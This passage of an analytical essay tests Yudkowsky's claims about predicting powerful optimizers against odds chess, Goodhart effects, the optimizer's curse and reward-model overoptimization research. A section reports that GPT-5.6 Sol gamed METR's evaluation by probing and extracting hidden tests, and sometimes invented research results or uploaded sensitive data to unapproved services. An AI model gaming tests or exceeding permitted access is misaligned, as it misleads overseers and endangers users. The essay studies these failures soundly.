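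### How large a handicap skill can overcome

Some goals are neither easy nor impossible, but can be reached with enough skill. Chess players have long measured that skill with *odds chess*, in which the stronger player starts without one of her pieces. The rating estimate mentioned earlier put AlphaZero without its queen at about 1,500 points. Since then, volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, specifically for odds games. People had played more than a million games against them by December 2025.

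The estimate was far too low for fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, people need to be nearly as strong as an international master (typically rated around 2,400) to break even against the program when it plays without a queen.

The newest results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), written by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster on the project. The program started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who came out ahead over 30 games in a row. With three minutes a side, the program scored over 86 per cent in about the first 300 games, so Kaufman added an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at this slower speed. Only Jeffery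 Xiong, whose international blitz rating is over 2,700, came out ahead, by 20–14. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 25–32.

*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, had similar trouble with smaller handicaps. He drew a match of even faster games in which the program had no queen, but lost at blitz when it lacked a rook or only a knight. People did better in slower games. Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion then rated 2,473, narrowly won an eight-game match at knight odds in January 2025, according to the Vietnamese news story *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress). He won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked and symmetrical, a kind of position that chess programs have long played poorly.

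| Program starts without | Human opponent | Time for the human player | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| A knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
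| A queen (the opponent lacks a knight) | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

The program's results at rook odds correspond to a rating of 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman would expect extra thinking time to make a difference of about 500 points in ordinary chess, compared with about 600 here. Much of the program's apparent ability to overcome the handicap therefore comes from its opponents' lack of time. Even in the slow games, though, opponents had to play extremely well to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an extra rook unless a standard program rated his play at least 97 per cent accurate, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

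The programmers also found that looking further ahead is not enough. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested the program without its queen against a fixed opponent. With the standard search method, the program won 23 per cent of its games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 per cent at 800 and only 25 per cent at 20,000. The standard method models an opponent who finds good replies, and those replies improve as the search deepens. A player without a queen has no good move against an opponent who never errs. Joshi's method stops improving the opponent's modelled replies after a fixed number of looks but continues to search for the program's own best moves. With this method, the program won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of its games at the same three search sizes.

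A version of the program with a network trained specially for odds games improved in the same way. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara won a knight-odds match against a strong ordinary network in March 2024, with six wins, two losses and two draws. That December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, scored one win, six losses and seven draws against the specialised one.

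So what is attainable depends on the opponent, and the same handicap can be decisive against one and trivial against another. A player who is a rook down wins only if her opponent makes mistakes, and a program that expects those mistakes can steer towards positions where people make them. An optimizer can't overcome a law of physics this way, because there are no mistakes to exploit.

These are mostly the project's own figures, and some of Kaufman's conclusions rest on few games. He estimates that in slow chess the program at knight odds is an even match for a grandmaster rated about 2,600, but he cites only one win, against an international master in Jerusalem, as confirmation. Benjamin had beaten an earlier version with a much lower rating. Many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers or young adults, who were probably stronger than their ratings. The broad pattern holds despite these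 caveats. The program did not beat Xiong or Benjamin, so its strength was not enough to predict a win against anybody from any starting position, but it did better against almost everybody else than the arithmetic of pawns and ratings would have predicted.

### Routes that nobody has thought of

Defenders of the argument say that most real problems have more solutions than anybody can list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool their house. They might understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they wouldn't realise that it would work. Arbital uses the term *strong cognitive uncontainability* for an agent's ability to win by using facts we don't know, in ways we wouldn't recognise as winning even if we saw them beforehand.

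*Strong uncontainability* makes the point more general. If people applied all of modern science and technology to today's problems, a tenth-century observer could not check most of the best solutions. We have no obvious reason to think ours is the first century to know every useful fact, so a mind far ahead of ours should be able to surprise us as we would surprise that observer.

History supports this, but later knowledge has also ruled out some methods. A tenth-century alchemist who assumed that people would someday achieve everything he wished for would have expected them to fly, make gold from lead by chemistry, and brew an elixir of immortality. People did learn to fly, but chemists can't turn lead into gold and physicians have no such elixir.

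Known laws also limit inventions that nobody has made yet. In the air conditioner example, any machine that moves 1,000 joules of heat out of a room at 20°C into outdoor air at 35°C needs at least 1,000 × 15/293, or about 51 joules of work, where 293 is the room's temperature in kelvins. A physicist can apply this limit to a design she has never seen and would not understand. She doesn't have to believe that the design works without power, even if how it works would surprise her.

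Yudkowsky developed the optimistic side of this in "Returns on Unknown Unknowns", a part of his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He concluded that possibilities we don't know about should, on balance, raise our estimate of what a very capable mind can do. This is to be expected, since a planner can exploit the useful possibilities it discovers and ignore the useless ones.

A small calculation shows both how strong this reasoning is and where it fails. Suppose that there are *n* possible routes to a goal, that each has a probability *q* of working, and that the routes succeed or fail independently. Then

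P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If there are 300 independent routes to a goal and each has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95. A forecaster could reasonably be 95 per cent sure that the goal is reachable while expecting any particular route to fail.

But the routes may all depend on one condition, such as whether the laws of physics permit the result at all. If *r* is the probability that the condition holds, the answer becomes

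P(at least one works) = r × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

If r is 0.5, the chance is about 0.48, and adding more routes can't raise it above 0.5. For a perpetual-motion machine, r is practically zero, so millions of untried designs add nothing. The reasoning proves too much only when someone treats routes that share an obstacle as independent. Unknown facts can also include new shared obstacles, which a planner can't choose to ignore. The calculation addresses only whether a route exists, and the capability premise has to address whether the optimizer can find it.

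### Hanson and Deutsch

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in that debate, would ask where the numbers come from, since nobody has counted the unknown routes to anything or observed how often they work. In the debate, Hanson argued that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, general concepts that pick out some details and neglect others, so we should test them on nearby cases that we know well before applying them to distant ones. He preferred to reason about the future of AI from familiar ideas such as economic growth and innovation, which people had tried on many earlier cases.

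By this standard, "optimization power" deserves some trust. It gives good forecasts of chess results, and the odds games have extended it to players who start with a serious disadvantage. But the odds games also show that a forecast can be badly wrong even when a case differs only slightly from familiar ones. The rating estimate for queen odds was off by hundreds of points, although the game, the board and the kind of opponent were the same. A forecast that a mind will steer a whole civilization to a good outcome goes much further beyond familiar cases, and we have no similar record from which to estimate the size or direction of any error.

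Yudkowsky could answer that Hanson's abstractions are also being extrapolated beyond the cases they were tested on. Economic growth theory is based on records of economies in which humans did the thinking, so it is untested on economies where they don't. Hanson's rule doesn't settle which of the two untested extrapolations is right, but it is a reason not to be very confident in either.

The physicist David Deutsch's objection goes deeper, because it would apply even to somebody with excellent data. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he builds on the philosopher Karl Popper, who had argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific means. If we could work out today what we will discover only tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. History depends heavily on what people discover, so we can't predict its course either. Deutsch distinguishes prediction from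 prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 hadn't conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they could not have given them any probability, even a low one.

Popper's reasoning closely resembles Vinge's Principle, with discoveries in place of chess moves. It shows that we can't know the content of a discovery in advance, just as an amateur can't know Kasparov's moves. But we may still be able to predict a result that depends on discoveries, as the airport passenger does when she trusts her friend to find a way round any closed road.

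Deutsch even argues for the attainability premise. He holds that any physical change the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. If he is right, the obstacles to a good future are either laws of physics or missing knowledge. But that doesn't establish when anyone will find the knowledge, or whether a given optimizer will find it before something goes wrong.

His objection is stronger the longer the optimizer has to work and the more it learns. In half an hour, the friend is unlikely to learn that he can't reach the airport, or to learn anything that changes his mind about going. An optimizer that shaped the world for centuries would make many discoveries, and some of them might reveal obstacles that nobody had imagined or change what it was trying to achieve. The history of unforeseen inventions therefore supports both sides, because it gives us reason to expect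 an optimizer to find routes we can't think of but also makes us less sure where they will lead.

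## The objection that almost right preferences lead to bad surprises

An optimizer that finds routes nobody has thought of will also do things along the way that nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes from this that people can never be sure an advanced AI is safe. Another reason to worry is that a strong search tends to find the cases where the optimizer's preferences differ from ours.

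### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can predict exactly and consistently what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
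3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so nobody can do what step 1 supposes.

The proof works only if "accurately predict" means that the predictor can name every decision, including the hard ones, unaided and as quickly as the machine makes it. It then establishes Vinge's Principle. If the phrase means only getting most decisions right, step 3 does not follow. Someone who can guess 60 per cent of a chess program's moves will still lose to it, because one blunder among the other 40 per cent is enough.

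People who want an AI to be safe, however, need to know that none of its decisions will be disastrous, and they can know this without predicting every decision. A spectator who can't predict any of Kasparov's moves can still be certain that his light-squared bishop will never stand on a dark square, because bishops move only diagonally. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion also requires the premise that no property of an AI both guarantees safety and can be established beforehand. That premise may be true, but he does not address it in his proof.

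He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. But engineers don't need a method that works for every program, because they can try to write one program that is easy to check. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that a simple noughts-and-crosses program is completely safe and that people can verify it from its source code, but doubts that anyone could do the same for a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself.

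### Undesirable paths to desirable ends

Yampolskiy also claims that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are "completely undesirable and unsafe". For example, people could eradicate a disease with a vaccine, but also by killing everyone who carries the disease.

A defender of Yudkowsky's argument can reply that a complete preference ordering ranks the paths too. If an "outcome" includes everything that happens on the way, eradication by vaccine and eradication by killing are different outcomes, and the ordering ranks the vaccine far higher. The number of bad paths then doesn't matter. The friend driving to the airport had 242 wrong routes and took the right one, because he chose his route rather than drawing one at random.

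Suppose a million paths lead to the end of the disease and 999 in every 1,000 do serious harm. An optimizer that cares only about ending the disease, and picks among the paths at random, will do serious harm 99.9 per cent of the time. If it also prefers quick paths, it may do harm even more often, since skipping the safety trials saves years. But an optimizer with the complete preference ordering will pick one of the thousand harmless paths.

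Yampolskiy's claim is therefore a good objection to goals that describe only an end state. To extend it to complete orderings, he has to argue that nobody will manage to give an AI one, and he makes a start on this when he notes that people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". His 2020 paper quotes a definition by a researcher named Worley that shows how much a complete ordering demands. An AI is aligned with humanity over a set of choices if, for every pair *x* and *y* in the set,

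humanity ranks *y* at least as high as *x* ⇒ the AI ranks *y* at least as high as *x*.

If the choices are whole histories of the world, the definition covers how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. A single pair in the wrong order violates it. (In another respect the definition is too lenient, because an AI indifferent between all choices would satisfy it.) Any ordering people build will almost certainly have some pairs wrong, so we need to know how much damage a few wrong pairs can do.

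### Why a larger search makes errors matter more

An optimizer often can't measure what people want, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a test score. Suppose somebody wants a working program, and an optimizer chooses the candidate that scores highest on a set of tests. One candidate in every hundred is worthless but gets a perfect score. The tests rank all the other candidates correctly.

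In a list of 1,000 candidates with 10 cheats, there are 499,500 pairs, and the tests put 9,900 of them in the wrong order. The proxy is therefore right about 98 per cent of the pairs. Yet the optimizer will choose a worthless program, because the tests rank all 10 cheats at the top.

If the optimizer looks at only 10 candidates drawn at random, the chance that at least one is a cheat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 100 candidates it is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is more than 99.99 per cent. The tests are equally accurate in all three cases. The larger search fails more often because it is more likely to find an error it can exploit. People often express this as Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

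### The optimizer's curse

Errors also mislead the optimizer when nobody cheats and every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. The analysts have usually overestimated the value of that option, so the executive is usually disappointed.

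Lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Every option has a true value of 0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty, although the option with that estimate is still worth 0.

Usually some options really are better than others. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. Their true values V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error X with the same distribution:

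U = V + X.

Since variances add, U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best-looking option has a proxy score of about √2 × 3.24 = 4.6. On average, the true value of an option with proxy score *u* is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2.

The best-looking option is therefore worth about 2.3 on average. Half of its score is real, and the other half is luck.

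| Options examined | Proxy score of the best-looking option | Its true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The disappointment, which is the difference between the second and third columns, grows from 1.1 to 3.4 as the search grows, but the true value grows just as fast. Because of the curse, someone who relies on this proxy gets less than it predicts. She still gets about 70 per cent of what a perfect ordering would have given her, and always does much better than if she had picked at random.

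The curse also weakens when the options are far apart. Smith and Winkler issued a correction in 2007, because a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment shrink too quickly. These are the figures for three options whose true values are increasingly far apart:

| Separation between true values | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
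|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

An optimizer with a noisy ranking of options will seldom confuse a very good option with a very bad one, as long as the errors are small compared with the differences in value between them.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. In the example with 1,000 options, this means halving every score. The order of the options stays the same, but the forecast for the top option falls from 4.6 to 2.3 and is right on average. When some estimates are more reliable than others, the order can change too. One of Lukeprog's readers gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had a label that was certain to be accurate, and it said 50 coins. The labels on the other nine had large random errors, and the highest said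 60. All nine contained 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box labeled 60 would get five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box held.

Other readers asked where the prior would come from. This is a serious difficulty, because somebody trying to predict a powerful optimizer can discount the result she expects only if she knows roughly how large the errors in the optimizer's preference ordering are. One reader expected a superintelligence to have the same problem with its own estimates, since the universe will always be more complicated than any model of it.

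### Errors with heavy tails

In that example, the true value keeps rising because large errors are as rare as large true values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when very large errors are more common. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so that

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

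The normal distribution is light-tailed. Suppose instead that the errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance of an error larger than *x* (for *x* of at least 1). The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 38, while hardly any of the true values is above 3, so the errors almost entirely determine which option the optimizer chooses. The chosen option's true value is less than 0.1 on average, compared with 2.3 when the errors were normal. With a million options, the largest error is typically about 1,200, and the expected true value falls to around 0.003. As the number of options grows, the chosen option's score rises without limit, but its expected true value approaches that of a random pick.

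Kwa and colleagues were interested in a common way of training language models, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer, and they then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from the reward model's mistakes, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

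D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original probability of an answer *x* and P(x) is its probability after training. The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. With the 1/x² distribution, the original probability of an answer with an error above a million is 10⁻¹². Suppose training raises that to 1 in 100,000 and leaves the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged. The average reward goes up by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015, so the penalty is negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that rewards of any size are possible in this way at an arbitrarily small divergence. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although here it means only that the model behaves almost exactly as before and its answers are on average no better.

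With light-tailed errors, the trick incurs too large a penalty, because extreme errors are so rare that making them even slightly common requires a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the expected true value rise without limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. On random strings of text, the result for one reward model was less clear, with a single outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Giving the best text they found as 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, while causing a large divergence. The evidence therefore suggests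 light tails, which is good news for approximate preferences. But the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors in them, and they think the assumption of independence is probably false in practice.

Independence matters because, when the errors are unrelated to the true value, heavy tails can at worst bring the result back to the average. The result can be worse than a random pick only if a high score is itself a sign of something bad, as it was with the programs that fooled the tests.

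### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed that this happens with learned rewards. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the true reward changed.

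One of their methods was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the true reward follows

R(d) = d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The αd term makes the reward rise at first, and the −βd² term eventually pulls it down. The peak is at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance all the gain has gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than if nobody had optimized at all. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

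| Distance *d* | Answers compared (*n*) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, described by the formula d × (α − β log d).

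They point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since with such errors the true value would always rise with the proxy. They mainly blame a different kind of error. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after answers become far too long. They had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The fall was gentler with larger reward models.

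A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is evidence against the idea that more capable systems always exploit errors more. But Gao and colleagues considered these GPT-3 models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for systems that could.

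Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the height of the peak depends on the amount of human feedback. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained them on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly as

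√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons. This is extremely slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fits almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or to √M fits far worse. The pattern also held when about a third of the comparisons had the wrong answer.

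Their theory also implies a rule for how far to optimize: the divergence should grow about as fast as log(pM), where *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Developers who stop earlier miss improvements, and those who go further risk over-optimizing. Nobody has yet tested this rule with human judges. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a language model against their proxies. They mention a related model from 2026, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that optimizes for consequences across a very large space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability.

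### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

In these experiments a second model was used in place of the truth, but in June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, met the same problem in an ordinary evaluation. It was trying to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to discover the secret tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

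The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. From other evidence, METR believes that the model is not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

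Someone who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol was good at passing tests could have predicted that its code would pass many of them, without predicting how. For the outcome class "the tests pass", this is the kind of forecast Yudkowsky describes, and the hidden exploit was a creative surprise. But whoever sets such a task wants a program that works, and one that passes by reading the answers may not work. The capability premise supports the forecast of a high score, but forecasting a good result also requires the preference premise. Here the gap between the high score and the good result was a factor of more than 20, with over 270 hours for the former and 11.3 for the latter.

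The case does not show that the model has a settled preference for cheating, since METR thinks that the instructions and the wording of the tasks also affect how often it cheats. Serious lapses were much rarer in everyday work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its employees and found that in about 1 in 400 the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI blamed overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumed anything not forbidden was allowed. These lapses reflect something missing from the model's preference ordering, as Yampolskiy's point about paths would lead us to expect. A user with 400 such tasks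 can expect about 399 to go without a surprise of this kind, but she has a 63 per cent chance of at least one if they occur independently.

### How approximate preferences could be good enough

That record is one reason to think approximate preferences may suffice. People never hire a builder or elect a government that shares their preferences exactly, and the results are often good anyway. By the calculations above, the same would be true of a much stronger optimizer if the errors are light-tailed and independent of what we value, because more optimization then always helps. Optimizing even a proxy that was half noise raised the true value from 0 to 2.3.

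The conditions are hard to check because they concern the extremes, where people have the least evidence. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxies agreed with the true reward well enough to improve the answers at first. An observer who saw only the proxy's scores could not have told from that early improvement where the true reward would peak. The researchers could locate the peak because they had the true reward for comparison.

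Developers can also limit the optimization and stop before the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping early. If the peak is at d = 2.5, as in the invented example, a developer who stops at 2 still gets 1.20 out of a possible 1.25. Developers lose more by stopping early when they hope for a creative surprise, because they give up the best outcomes along with the worst, as they would by restricting an AI to futures they had imagined.

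Correction along the way looks more promising, because it allows the optimizer to go further. Developers can optimize for a while, collect new human judgements of the answers that the model now gives, train a new reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds adds

β × d × log k

to the final true reward under reinforcement learning. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5. Going a distance of 7.4 in a single round uses up the entire gain and leaves the reward at about zero. In four rounds, the same distance gives a reward of about 5.1. The reason is the same as for the pinball player who nudges the ball after every bounce, since each correction comes before the error has had time to grow.

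The calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. It also assumes that the judges can recognize a good result. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback only to *look* as if it was grasping a ball. More rounds of feedback from the same judges would have rewarded the same trick. Correction also requires that people survive each mistake and can still change the system. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper repeats the warning that people may get many attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

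Yampolskiy writes that for risks to human existence, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is right that a small risk adds up if people take it often enough. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. But if better preferences cut the yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, that chance rises to 99 per cent, even though the system is still not perfectly safe. Yampolskiy also recommends striving for "Safer AI", which would be pointless if partial safety had no value.

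## What superhuman chess and Go programs show

The rules of chess and Go define winning in advance, and anyone can check the result. The best programs in both games have been far stronger than people for years, and their games are on record. We can use these games to test separately the two halves of Yudkowsky's claim, that a stronger player's moves are harder to predict and that its results are easier to predict.

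### Who finds strong moves hard to predict

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, recalls in *Chess and Informatics* (2017) that he stayed away from computer chess for twenty years, until accusations of cheating at the 2006 world championship match drew him in. He then developed statistical tests that compare a player's moves with a strong program's. The tests have to allow for the player's rating because better players choose the program's top-ranked move more often, which makes them easier for the program to predict.

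A weaker predictor has the opposite experience. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, introduced Maia, a family of programs that predict people's moves instead of looking for the best ones. They trained each program on 12 million online games between players in a single 100-point rating band. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, later compared several of these programs, a new version of their own and the chess program Stockfish on players of three strengths:

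| Predictor | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on players rated about 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2, trained on all levels | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Stockfish (strongest of three settings) | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |

Vinge's Principle concerns predictors weaker than the player, so the first row is the relevant one. It is an imperfect test, because that program learned only from weak players and might predict masters' moves badly simply because their play is unfamiliar.

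McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared versions of Leela Chess Zero from different stages of its training, counting how often two versions chose the same move in positions from human games. This comparison is cleaner because none of the versions had learned to imitate anybody. The weakest version agreed with four progressively stronger ones in 44, 36, 31 and 28 per cent of positions. Agreement is the same in both directions, so when a master and a beginner each predict that the other will play the move they would choose themselves, they are wrong equally often.

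Beginners are hard to predict for a different reason. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer program, Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of the moves in a standard set of online blitz games. Its accuracy seems to level off at around 50 per cent for weak and average players. Monroe and colleagues think this is because such players are inconsistent, and no model can remove that uncertainty. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to work out. Making the model larger improved its predictions several times as much for them as for weaker players. Accuracy still falls for players rated above 2600, and it is unknown whether a better model would remove that drop. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which used much simpler statistics of move sequences, found that accuracy dropped in the middle of the game, especially for novices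 and experts.

A program has to do some of the calculation experts do to predict their moves. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia look ahead before predicting ordinary players, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. But *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) found that looking ahead improved the program Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

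The link between predicting a player's moves and playing well is even clearer when that player is a program. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks of similar size to imitate Leela. One predicted Leela's move 58.5 per cent of the time and played 83 rating points better than another that did so 56.6 per cent of the time. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) cites a network, trained on 15 billion examples, that predicts Stockfish's first choice 63.5 per cent of the time and plays at grandmaster level against people online. As Vinge's Principle would suggest, these networks, which predict only some of the moves, have only some of the strength of the programs they imitate. They shouldn't be expected to reach 100 per cent, because many positions have several equally good moves and Leela's choice among them is partly random.

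### A random copy of an expert, built and tested

Zhang and colleagues wanted an opponent that plays like a person, and one version of Allie turned out to be very close to Yudkowsky's RYK. It forecasts what somebody of its opponent's rating would play, then draws its move at random with those probabilities. A second version always plays the move that it considers likeliest for a player rated 2500. A third combines the forecasts with looking ahead. In all, 2,412 people played 7,483 online blitz games against these and two other programs. The table gives the rating that each version's results correspond to:

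| How Allie chooses its move | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws it from the forecast | 1134 | 2136 |
| Plays the likeliest move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Forecasts and looks ahead | 1196 | 2528 |

The random copy of a beginner is about as good as the beginner, because a beginner's moves depend little on the hidden facts of a position. The random copy of an expert is more than 350 points worse than the expert, a gap that Yudkowsky predicted, and it scored only 11 per cent against players rated above 2400.

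Always playing the most likely move helped, as the five-junction example suggested, but this version still lost three-quarters of its games against players rated above 2400. Only the version that did some calculation of its own matched them. Allie had also learned from 91 million games, so its forecasts were much better informed than those of the weak amateur in Yudkowsky's example. The amateur's random copy of Kasparov would presumably do far worse.

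### When the winner is predictable

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. He lost his second match against Deep Blue in 1997, and in 2003 he drew matches against two programs running on commercially available servers. When he described these matches in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), a $50 program for a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters. He thought contests between people and machines had been interesting only from about 1994 to 2004. Before and after that decade, anyone could predict which side would win, even without being able to predict the moves.

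Kasparov's account suggests that results become predictable when one player is much better than the other, however strong both are. Monroe and colleagues ran 2,000 games between two versions of Leela, both far stronger than any human. The better version was ahead by about 110 rating points and won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. Anyone who knew about that gap could have confidently predicted which version would win the match, but the most likely result of any single game was a draw.

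Strength does make the result easier to predict, because strong players seldom lose from a winning position. Monroe and colleagues also trained small networks to predict both the next move and the final result from a mid-game position. For games that Leela played against itself, one network got 58.5 per cent of the moves and 89.0 per cent of the results right. For blitz games between people, another network got 55.4 per cent of the moves right but only 62.8 per cent of the results. The comparison is rough, since the networks and positions were different and evenly matched programs often draw. Still, it fits Yudkowsky's description, in which the individual steps are hard to foresee but the outcome is not.

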